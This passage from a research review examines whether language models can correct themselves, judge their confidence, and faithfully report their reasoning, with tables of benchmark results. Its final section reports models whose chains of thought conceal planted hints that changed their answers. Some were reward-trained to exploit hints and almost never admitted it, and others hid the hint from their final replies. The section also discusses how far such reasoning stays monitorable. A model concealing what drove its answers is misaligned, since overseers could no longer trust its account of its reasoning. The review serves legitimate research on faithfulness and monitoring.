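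As with SAGE-32B's check, passing does not show how the model reached its answer, because a correct guess would pass too. The model can also repeat its original mistake during the check. Suppose a taxi charges £2 plus £3 a mile, and a trip costs £14. A model that swaps the two charges will answer 5.5 miles instead of 4. If it swaps them again when checking, it gets 3 + 2 × 5.5 = 14 and accepts the wrong answer.

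### Correction without outside feedback

When a model reviews its answer, the feedback can come from the model itself, from a tool such as a code interpreter, or from another model. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studied the case where the model has only its own judgment. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using the review. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

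| Model and benchmark | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 (70B), GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier researchers had reported large improvements on some of the same benchmarks, but they had used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues reproduced those gains. With the key, GPT-3.5's score rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. Random guessing would have raised it almost as much, to 87.9%, because two guesses among the four options left after a wrong first answer find the right one half the time.

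Without the answer key, the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. SAGE-32B's error formula left out the correct answers lost to such false alarms.

GPT-4 started at 95.5% accuracy, so fixing half of its errors would add 2.25 points. Changing 2.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. A model that starts out more accurate therefore needs more reliable reviews to benefit from them.

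Huang and colleagues also found that some apparent gains from self-correction came from a poor first prompt. "Self-Refine" had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44.0% to 67.0% on a task in which the model had to write text containing a list of given concepts. Its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

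Later results are more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods across a range of models, using about 100 questions from each dataset. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its answer, raised the average score from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 75.1% to 81.8% on the MATH competition problems. But simply telling the models to reason step by step gave 92.0% on GSM8K. Reflexion, run without the external tools it was designed for, lowered the GSM8K score to 67.6%.

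Their largest gains were on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where Self-Refine raised the average from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. The lower starting score suggests that the basic prompt had some other problem, perhaps producing answers that could not be scored. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing that problem.

### The equal-computation test

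A model's answers can improve simply because it writes more. *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, Wong and colleagues, 2024) cites an early experiment in which a chain-of-thought prompt that asked only for intermediate steps, not a review, raised GPT-3's score on GSM8K from 15.6% to 46.9%.

Majority voting, or self-consistency, also helps. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is used. A model that gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, with independent errors, reaches 65% with three votes and 73% with nine. This gain doesn't require the model to recognize any of its errors. A fair trial of reflection should therefore compare it with voting that uses the same amount of computation.

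Huang and colleagues ran this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. On GSM8K, one GPT-3.5 answer scored 76.7%. With six responses per question, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%; with nine, they scored 83.0% and 88.2%. Debate looks like successful correction only when compared with a single answer, because voting among the same number of independent answers did better. Voting also accounted for most of SAGE-32B's gain.

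Many other methods mix the two effects. *MDToC* (2025) describes a "metacognitive" system for mathematics with planning, monitoring and reviewing stages, but the review ends by choosing the most frequent valid answer. Testing whether the monitoring helped would require comparing the full system with voting alone.

Counting responses equalises computation only roughly, because a response in a debate may be longer and the model must also read the others' answers. Total tokens or processing time would be a better measure. Voting is also limited, because it needs answers that can be matched, which is simple for numbers but difficult for essays, and it cannot fix a mistake that the model makes in most of its attempts. A good review might help in those cases.

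### The claim of threefold self-correction

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) tested a prompt based on the psychologist Ann Brown's account of how people regulate their thinking. The model makes a plan, monitors its working for errors, and evaluates the result. They tried the prompt on the non-reasoning model Llama-3-8B and the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy in percent on four of their six benchmarks. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts what a piece of code will output, and in MBPP, it writes short programs.

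| Model and benchmark | Standard prompt | Step by step | Metacognitive prompting | Plan, monitor, evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 80.7 | 78.0 | 74.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama, CRUXEval-O | 5.3 | 25.6 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Llama, MBPP | 64.6 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| Llama, CorrectBench | 52.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 91.7 | 90.9 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Qwen, CRUXEval-O | 55.5 | 55.8 | 56.5 | 55.9 |
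| Qwen, MBPP | 74.9 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen, CorrectBench | 79.0 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

On GSM8K, the new prompt increased Llama's error rate from 19% to 30%. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the model loses track of the mathematics while following the required format. They count CorrectBench as a success because the new prompt improved Llama's performance by 15 points over the standard prompt, but the plain step-by-step instruction improved it by 22. Qwen handled the format much better, though the new prompt never clearly beat both older prompts in these four tests.

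The abstract nevertheless reports a threefold increase in successful self-correction. This figure comes from a separate study in which volunteers examined 580 pairs of Qwen's responses to GSM8K and CorrectBench questions, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. With the new prompt, Qwen made 24 initial errors and improved its answer in 12 of those cases, or 50%. With the other prompts combined, it made 43 initial errors and improved its answer in 7 cases, or 16%.

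Almost half of those 43 errors came from the standard prompt, where Qwen improved only 1 answer in 20. That prompt asks for an answer without intermediate steps, which leaves little room in the response for a correction. With the step-by-step prompt, Qwen improved 3 answers in 12. The new prompt's rate is twice as high, but with so few errors, a difference at least this large would often occur by chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.28). The published counts also don't show how often each prompt led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

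Excluding ties, the volunteers judged the new prompt's responses more trustworthy in 84% of comparisons. They also recorded fewer errors in those responses, although the difference from the step-by-step prompt alone was not statistically significant. On the full GSM8K benchmark, Qwen was no more accurate with the new prompt than with the standard one. Visible planning and checking probably make a response more convincing even when they do little to improve its accuracy.

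Elenjical and colleagues did not include majority voting in their accuracy tests. They also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model working on competition mathematics. On AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, Qwen scored 4.8% with the standard prompt and 5.9% with the new one. Many of its attempts may have reached the token limit.

### Assessing difficulty before answering

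In Oh's system, which is based on John Flavell's model of cognitive monitoring, the language model rates a problem's difficulty from 0 to 1 and chooses a strategy before solving it. A higher rating raises the limit on the solution's length, from 400 tokens up to 800, and makes sampling slightly more random. The model then scores its solution for coherence, plausibility, consistency and whether it answers the question. If the average score is below 0.85, the model revises the difficulty rating and starts again, for up to three cycles.

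In a trial with Llama-3.1-8B on 659 GSM8K problems, this system solved 75.4%, compared with 68.4% for Self-Refine and 67.1% for self-verification. It took 9.6 seconds per problem on average, compared with 7.0 for Self-Refine and 7.5 for self-verification. It averaged 1.3 cycles, compared with 2.0 for Self-Refine, and solved about 70% of the problems on the first cycle. Oh suggests that assessing the task first leads to better initial solutions, so the gain would come mainly from preparation rather than from correcting errors.

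During preparation, the model chose from a list of 20 strategies that other researchers had compiled by having GPT-4, a much stronger model, label the skills needed for GSM8K problems. The other two methods had no such list, so a fair control would give the model the strategies without asking it to rate difficulty.

Oh did not test a plain prompt either. In the trial by Elenjical and colleagues, the older Llama-3-8B scored 80.7% on GSM8K with a standard prompt, higher than any of Oh's three methods did. This shows that beating two other elaborate methods is not enough to establish a benefit, though it doesn't prove that Oh's procedure made the model worse, because the models, instructions and problem samples differ. Oh presents the results as preliminary and acknowledges that self-verification remains unreliable.

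### Looking for missing premises

Many questions have no number to hide and recompute. *Self-Awareness before Action* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABA, a method for detective stories, where the clues are scattered and no new information will arrive. The model first sorts the story into events and attaches the relevant details to each one, for example linking a suspect's trip upstairs to the poison stored there. It then lists the missing information it needs to solve the case, turns each gap into questions, and proposes hypotheses to answer them. It repeats this until it finds no more gaps or reaches a limit.

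With DeepSeek-V3, SABA identified the culprit in a reported 79.3% of the most difficult cases. A vote over five answers scored 62.7%, and the best competing method, Graph of Thoughts, scored 69.8%. SABA used 9.2 times as much computation as a direct answer, compared with 12.0 times for voting and 35.7 times for Graph of Thoughts. These results appear to provide evidence that other trials lack, because SABA beat voting while using less computation.

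The reported settings make the result less convincing. Fan and colleagues say they set the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, to zero in all experiments. Voting helps only when the answers vary, and five attempts at zero temperature should be nearly identical. Yet voting scored 17 points higher than a single chain of thought. Either Fan and colleagues used different settings for voting or something else produced the gain.

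There were also only 11 of these difficult cases, which makes 33 attempts over three runs. If each attempt is either right or wrong, a score of 79.3% is impossible, because 26 successes would be 78.8% and 27 would be 81.8%. The reported standard deviation of 1.2 points would also be impossible, because even one extra success in one run would produce a standard deviation of more than 4. The researchers may have given partial credit or asked several questions about each case, but their description of the measure mentions neither.

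SABA was also tested with parts removed to see which mattered. A version that identified gaps but lacked the organised evidence and controlled filling of gaps scored 65.8% on the difficult cases. Without gap identification, the score was 61.7%. Finding gaps seems to add about 4 points by itself, and the full system adds another 13.5. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that require several unstated steps, the version without gap identification scored 76.7%, below the 82.0% for asking the question directly. Some of SABA's self-assessment may therefore compensate for problems that the rest of the procedure creates.

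SABA also led on three larger public benchmarks, but mostly by smaller margins. It scored 78.6% on HotpotQA, compared with 78.0% for Graph of Thoughts. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, it scored 93.2%, compared with 89.6% for voting.

### What reasoning models change

Reasoning models often check and revise their work without a special prompt, so adding one means asking for more of what they already do. This probably explains why Elenjical and colleagues' prompt worsened Llama's arithmetic but barely changed Qwen's.

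Tie and colleagues concluded that further correction takes reasoning models much longer and makes them only slightly more accurate. Their evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model because its training drew on one, stayed close to its starting scores, but QwQ improved on most of the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' survey cites research linking built-in reflection to higher accuracy, as well as research in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection.

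For these models, better control may do more to reduce computation than to correct errors. *Meta-R1* (2025) adds a separate supervisory level to reasoning models and claims accuracy improvements of up to 27.3% over other methods, using 15.7% to 32.7% of the unmodified models' tokens. Extra computation could not explain a gain made with less than a third of the usual tokens, so the result would be important if other researchers confirmed it.

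A more recent design uses the model's own ratings to decide when to try again. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), before solving a problem, the model estimates whether it will succeed, and it rates its answer afterwards. If it tries again, it receives its earlier answer and rating but not its reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning should make it less likely to repeat the same approach. A fresh run of the model then examines the attempts in random order, without the ratings or the history.

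This arrangement separates the decision to retry from the final choice of answer, so researchers could test the ratings in isolation by comparing them with random retries, a control that SAGE-32B's trials lacked.

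## Experiments on whether reflection improves a model's confidence judgments

Researchers can separate self-monitoring from the benefit of a second attempt by keeping a model's answer fixed and letting only its confidence change. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* with a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A reasoning model answers a question and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. A fresh run of the same model then reads the question and the first run's reasoning and answer, and rates how likely that answer is to be correct.

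Like SAGE-nano's inverse reasoning, this method looks back over finished reasoning, but it produces a number that researchers can compare with the answer key.

### Asking for a second rating

Mei and colleagues tried three prompts for the second run. In the neutral prompt, they told the model to think about the reasoning and give its confidence. In another, they told it to identify flaws in the reasoning before rating the answer. In the strictest prompt, they also asked for flaws but left out the first run's confidence, which might otherwise influence the new rating.

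They first measured the ordinary confidence ratings of four models released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All four scored above 90% on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, and about 10 to 20 points lower on StrategyQA and GPQA. They all scored below 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose developers included only those that GPT-4 got wrong at least once.

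The models usually gave confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers, so their calibration depended mostly on how easy the questions were. A model that always gives 90% confidence has a calibration error of 0.05 on a dataset where it gets 85% of the questions right, and 0.50 where it gets 40% right. Its error falls by one point for every point of accuracy it gains, so the correlation between accuracy and calibration error is −1. Mei and colleagues found a correlation of −1 for Gemini and −0.69 for Claude, which suggests that Claude's confidence reflected the difficulty of the dataset somewhat better. Each correlation is based on only five datasets.

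The introspection test used the three harder datasets and left out Gemini, whose reasoning was not available in a suitable form. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA and with the two prompts that asked for flaws. It worsened for Claude, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled, while the share in almost every band below 80% fell. Mei and colleagues plot each model's calibration errors but don't list the values, so the size of these changes is less clear than their direction.

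Averaged over the three models, the neutral prompt slightly increased the calibration error. Both flaw-finding prompts reduced it, although the strictest one increased it on StrategyQA.

Claude's confidence ratings went up after introspection. This does not fit the explanation suggested on the project page for *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), that introspection made Claude unnecessarily conservative because it was already well calibrated. In the paper, Mei and colleagues say only that the cause of introspection's effect on Claude may lie in details of the model that Anthropic has not published.

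### Whether lower confidence means better monitoring

An instruction to find flaws may lower a model's confidence whether or not the answer has any. If the model is overconfident, lower confidence alone improves calibration. Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right and rates them all at 90%. If a critical prompt lowers every rating to 70%, the calibration error falls from 0.50 to 0.30, but the ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On an easier dataset where the model is right 90% of the time, the same prompt would raise the error from 0 to 0.20.

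The averages look partly like the result of a uniform drop in confidence. The critical prompts helped most on SimpleQA, where the models were usually wrong, and the strictest prompt did slight harm on StrategyQA, where they were usually right. Mei and colleagues report calibration error and the largest gap in any bin, but no measure of discrimination such as AUROC. A useful control would be to subtract a fixed amount from every first confidence rating and check whether the ratings from the second run are any better than these adjusted ones.

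The published examples show how the ratings changed on individual questions. The chemistry question comes from GPQA. The date question comes from SimpleQA and asks when a Pakistani minister announced plans for a business council. The question about the star Sirius comes from StrategyQA. The table gives confidence in percent.

| Question and model | First answer | First rating | Neutral prompt | Find flaws | Find flaws, rating hidden |
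|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, o3-mini | Wrong | 95 | 95 | 75 | 80 |
| Chemistry, Claude | Wrong | 90 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Chemistry, DeepSeek | Wrong | 95 | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Date, o3-mini | Wrong | 70 | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Date, Claude | Wrong | 40 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Date, DeepSeek | Wrong | 95 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Sirius, o3-mini | Right | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sirius, Claude | Right | 95 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
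| Sirius, DeepSeek | Right | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Nine chosen examples can't establish a rate, and some of them differ from the average results. Claude's confidence in its wrong date fell, although its calibration on SimpleQA got worse overall. In these cases, though, the critical prompts lowered o3-mini's confidence in both of its wrong answers without lowering confidence in the correct answer about Sirius, which stayed the same or rose.

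The reviews are less impressive than some of the ratings. o3-mini lowered its confidence in the chemistry answer because the reasoning lacked detail, but it still called the answer plausible and did not find the error. Claude and DeepSeek had argued that a product with "hexahydro" in its name must keep that label after the reaction, which rules out the answer in the key. In all six of their reviews, the second run endorsed this argument.

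The examples also show two problems with hiding the first rating. DeepSeek's rating was not hidden, because its reasoning about the date already contained the words "Confidence: 95%". Its review described its own 95% as matching the first model's assessment. Claude had put its date and rating in the same brackets, so removing the rating probably removed the date as well. Its review under the strictest prompt criticized the reasoning for giving no specific month or final answer, and its confidence of 10% may reflect that missing answer rather than a more careful review. If this happened often, it would have distorted the results for that prompt.

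### Why the second run is not introspecting

The second run starts with an empty context and no access to the first run's cache, so the model can use only the text it receives and what it learned in training. This is the reverse of the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which only the cache could reveal the injected concept.

For some models, the second run did not include the original chain of thought. When a model's interface did not show its reasoning, Mei and colleagues told the model to include a reasoning trace in its response. OpenAI does not show o3-mini's full chain of thought, and its published traces are only a few sentences or short numbered points. The account evaluated in the second run was therefore probably written for the reader, and it may leave out or misrepresent part of what produced the answer.

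Mei and colleagues did not test how well a different model could rate the same answer after reading the same text. That model would be the equivalent of Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers. If it had similar ability and its ratings were equally good, the second run would have no privileged access. The same model may have one advantage, because it shares the first run's knowledge and so may fail to recall a fact that the first run only guessed. But it also shares the first run's false beliefs, as the chemistry reviews show, so a different model might be a better reviewer.

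The method can still be useful, because users mainly need to know which answers to check, and a rating based on weaknesses in the written reasoning can help with that.

### Whether reasoning makes models more or less overconfident

Mei and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning improves confidence judgments by running Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more.

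The paper's abstract says that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but on average across the datasets it improved calibration. The clearest evidence for the abstract's claim comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so the calibration error equals the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. This rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. However, if confidence in right answers, which this set excludes, rose even more, longer reasoning could still have improved discrimination.

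In the published version, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that on hard problems, longer reasoning concentrates the model's probabilities on the most likely continuation, which raises confidence without improving the answer. They could not check this because they did not have access to the models' probabilities.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, appear to have found the opposite. They compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of six datasets or subsets. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every confidence measure. The table gives some of the results on two sets of factual questions, with the reasoning model second in each pair.

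| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 71.5% | 0.130 | 0.749 | 51.1% | 0.302 | 0.721 |
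| EXAONE-Deep | 68.7% | 0.104 | 0.763 | 45.2% | 0.288 | 0.743 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 but better on both confidence measures, so higher accuracy cannot explain the improvement. But calibration usually improved more than discrimination. Qwen2.5-Instruct gave one of the two highest ratings to more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers, while R1-Distill-Qwen spread its ratings over a wider range.

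The difference is especially clear on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. R1-Distill-Qwen improved the Brier score from 0.416 to 0.305 but raised AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.537. Its confidence was less extreme but still separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance.

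In the three remaining comparisons, the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the multiple-choice format. A non-reasoning model tended to give 95% confidence when its answer matched one of the options, and 85% when nothing matched and it picked the closest one. The lack of a match revealed that its working was wrong, so the format helped it distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

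The two papers can both be right because they make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, while Mei and colleagues vary how much the same model reasons. Learning to reason could reduce overconfidence even if reasoning for longer then brought some of it back. The questions also differ in difficulty. The models Mei and colleagues tested got fewer than 40% right on SimpleQA, while those Yoon and colleagues tested got about 70% to 80% right on TriviaQA. On the harder NonambigQA, even the reasoning models in the table had calibration errors between 0.195 and 0.288. A reasoning model can also have a lower calibration error than a non-reasoning one and still be overconfident.

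The two studies also collected confidence ratings differently. Yoon and colleagues had the models reason about their confidence and then choose one of ten bands, with labels such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Mei and colleagues asked for any number from 0 to 100. But Yoon and colleagues found the same advantage for reasoning models when they asked for a plain number, so the bands probably don't explain the disagreement.

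To see where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues stopped the chain of thought at successive points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. In one example, the model answered Cleisthenes every time. Its confidence rose after it noted that he had also created the Council of 500, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him. Over many questions, calibration improved steadily as the chain went on for the reasoning models, but not for the non-reasoning models. Removing the parts of the chain that explored alternatives made calibration worse, while including examples of such exploration in the prompt helped the non-reasoning models.

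By contrast, telling a model to reason explicitly about its own confidence, the test closest to the idea behind reflective prompts, helped only a little. The improvement seems to come from considering other answers to the question, which also produces visible text that another model could use.

*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that models tend to express higher confidence when their reasoning is shorter. This could still be consistent with the finding on longer reasoning, because models probably write less when a question is easy. Short chains and high confidence can then go together even if extra reasoning on the same question raises confidence. The paper also reports that small reasoning models reply "I don't know" less often on factual questions, so better confidence ratings on the questions they answer may come with worse judgment about which questions to answer.

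### Games that replace confidence ratings

A model may write that it is "90%" confident because people write such numbers, whatever its internal uncertainty. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore adapted tests from research on animals, which can't rate their confidence in words but can decline a trial when uncertain. He first recorded how 17 language models answered scientific and factual questions under ordinary conditions, then tested them on the same questions.

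In the Delegate Game, the model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns how often the teammate was right. For each new question, the model then either answers or delegates to the teammate, aiming for as many correct answers as possible between them. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 60%. To do this well, the model needs some signal of that chance on each question, but it never has to state its confidence.

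A model could delegate hard questions without such a signal by responding to features any observer could see, like a question's length, technical content or obscure subject. Ackerman controlled for these features with partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together after removing what other measurements explain. He correlated each model's decisions with whether it had answered the question correctly earlier, and separately with the entropy of its earlier answers, while controlling for properties of the question and an estimate of its difficulty.

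The largest partial correlations were about 0.3 to 0.5, and even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the remaining variation in decisions. The models also relied heavily on surface cues to difficulty, sometimes instead of any internal signal, and their performance varied between question sets. Some models seemed reluctant to delegate at all, which Ackerman attributes to training on human feedback.

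This is still better evidence of an internal signal than the second ratings collected by Mei and colleagues, because the measured uncertainty is the particular model's own, and the model cannot see any written reasoning from the earlier answers. The evidence is not conclusive, because no set of controls captures every visible cue. Ackerman acknowledges this and adds that models may have learned facts about their own abilities in training. A direct comparison would be to have other models predict, from the question alone, when the first model will be wrong.

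The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it answered before. The model sees a question it has already answered, but not its answer. It is told that the earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To succeed, it has to predict its earlier answer and avoid it. In a control condition, the model is told only that its response was lost. If a model changes its answer 20% of the time in the control and 50% in the game, the extra 30 percentage points may show that it is predicting and avoiding its earlier answer.

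A model could also get that result by picking at random, choosing an implausible option or adding noise to its choice. Ackerman checked whether the new answers matched the model's original second choice more often than chance, which random or deliberately implausible choices would not do. He also checked that the answers had not become more random overall. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini met all the criteria on both question sets. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 passed the other checks, but their answers became more random.

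The models that did well in this game were not necessarily the ones that did well in the Delegate Game, so predicting an answer and judging its quality may be separate abilities. The models were also more likely to change answers they had been uncertain about, whereas a person who remembered an earlier answer would more easily avoid one they had been sure of. Some of this pattern could arise because uncertain answers are generally less stable, which the control condition is meant to account for.

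### Predicting errors from activations

The network may contain information about errors that doesn't affect its ratings or decisions. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, looked for this information with Gnosis, a system that reads a language model's hidden states and attention patterns as it generates a response, without changing the model. Gnosis compresses these into a fixed-size summary and predicts whether the answer is correct. It adds about 5 million parameters to models that have between 1.7 billion and 20 billion.

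Ghasemabadi and Niu report that Gnosis, a small predictor that reads a model's internal states, was more accurate and better calibrated than other such methods on mathematics, factual questions and academic subjects. It also beat much larger external models that judged the answers, which suggests that the activations may carry useful information that the text does not.

Part of the advantage could come from training, since the predictor has learned from many right and wrong answers, whereas a general-purpose judge may have had no such training. The predictor could also learn from the activations that certain kinds of question are hard, the same problem Ackerman tried to control for. To separate these explanations, researchers could train one predictor on the model's activations and another on the text alone, using the same examples. They could also feed the text to a second model and train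 a predictor on that model's activations. If the important information is specific to the computation that produced the answer, the predictor trained on the original model's activations should be the most accurate.

Even a decisive win for Gnosis would show only that the information is present in the language model's activations. Gnosis is a separate network that reads those activations, so the language model may not use the same signal when someone asks how sure it is. But a win would mean that a poor confidence rating need not reflect a lack of information, and that better training might bring the model's ratings closer to the information it has.

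### Training for calibrated confidence

Ordinary rewards give a model little reason to state its confidence accurately. If training rewards only the correct answer, a model receives the same reward whether it says 90% or 40%. Mei and colleagues point out that the objectives used in reinforcement learning from human feedback are not proper scoring rules, under which a model does best on average by giving its true probability.

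The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so developers could use it as a penalty. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model gives confidence $c$, the average penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$$

The average squared error between a model's stated confidence $c$ and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) is lowest when $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the average error is 0.49 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.24 if it states 40%. Mei and colleagues propose training reasoning models to reason about their uncertainty, but leave this to future work.

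Such training would not necessarily teach introspection. A model could learn to say 35% for every question about an obscure date because it usually gets about a third of them right. It would then be well calibrated on those questions without using any information about the particular answer. Researchers would need to test whether its confidence is still higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones among questions of similar type and difficulty.

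Mei and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better. Ackerman found that more recent models were generally better at monitoring their confidence, and the trend was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues, reviewing the field in July 2026, still found researchers divided. They list Ackerman's work among the studies that support some form of metacognition in language models, but cite three others that conclude models are far from making effective confidence judgments. They also cite work that questions whether these skills carry over between subjects, and how much feedback and training can improve them.

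## Tests of whether stated reasons match what changed the answer

To test whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones, researchers change something in the question. If the answer changes too, they check whether the model's explanation mentions what they changed. Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study used the same logic and found that position influenced which stockings people chose, though nobody mentioned it. Confidence ratings can't replace this kind of test, because they can only show which answers need checking.

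### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this test to chains of thought in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in where the right answers appeared in the worked examples. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought never mentioned them.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models by planting six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the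 time.

Young repeated the design with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A case counted only if the model chose a different option without the hint and switched to the hinted option with it, which happened in 20% to 45% of hinted runs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 69.7% of the chains of thought in these cases as acknowledging reliance on the hint, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation.

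DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice the 2025 figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge also affects the score. Young ran a second classifier, which accepted any chain containing a telltale phrase such as "professor said" and passed the rest to a panel of three other models. The table gives the percentage of chains that each method counted as acknowledging the hint.

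| What the hint says | Claude judge | Phrase matching and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag lists this option as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone obtained this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

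Almost every chain in the professor cases mentioned the professor, but the Claude judge classified only about half as depending on the professor's opinion. A chain might include that opinion and then give scientific reasons for the same option. Phrase matching would count this as disclosure, but the judge might not, and it isn't obvious which is right.

In Young's design, random variation between runs can also look like the effect of a hint. The design compares single runs, so a model whose answer varies between two options could switch to the hinted one by chance. A chain of thought that left out the hint would then be accurate, but the test would count it as unfaithful. Measuring how often the model switches to the same option without a hint would help correct for this.

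### How readable chains of thought remain

Many users see only a model's final reply, not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the reply did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. In Young's study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its chains of thought and in none of its replies. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so a brief reply might have given no reasons.

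Hints also differ in how much work a model must do to use them. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares simple hints with complex ones in eleven models. All eleven sometimes followed simple hints without mentioning them, even after correcting for how often they chose the same option with no hint. The models rarely used complex hints without mentioning them, except for Qwen3.5-122B, which did so at 17 percentage points above the no-hint rate. A likely reason is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one forward pass, so if it has to work out what the hint means, it may need to write down the steps, where a reader can see them.

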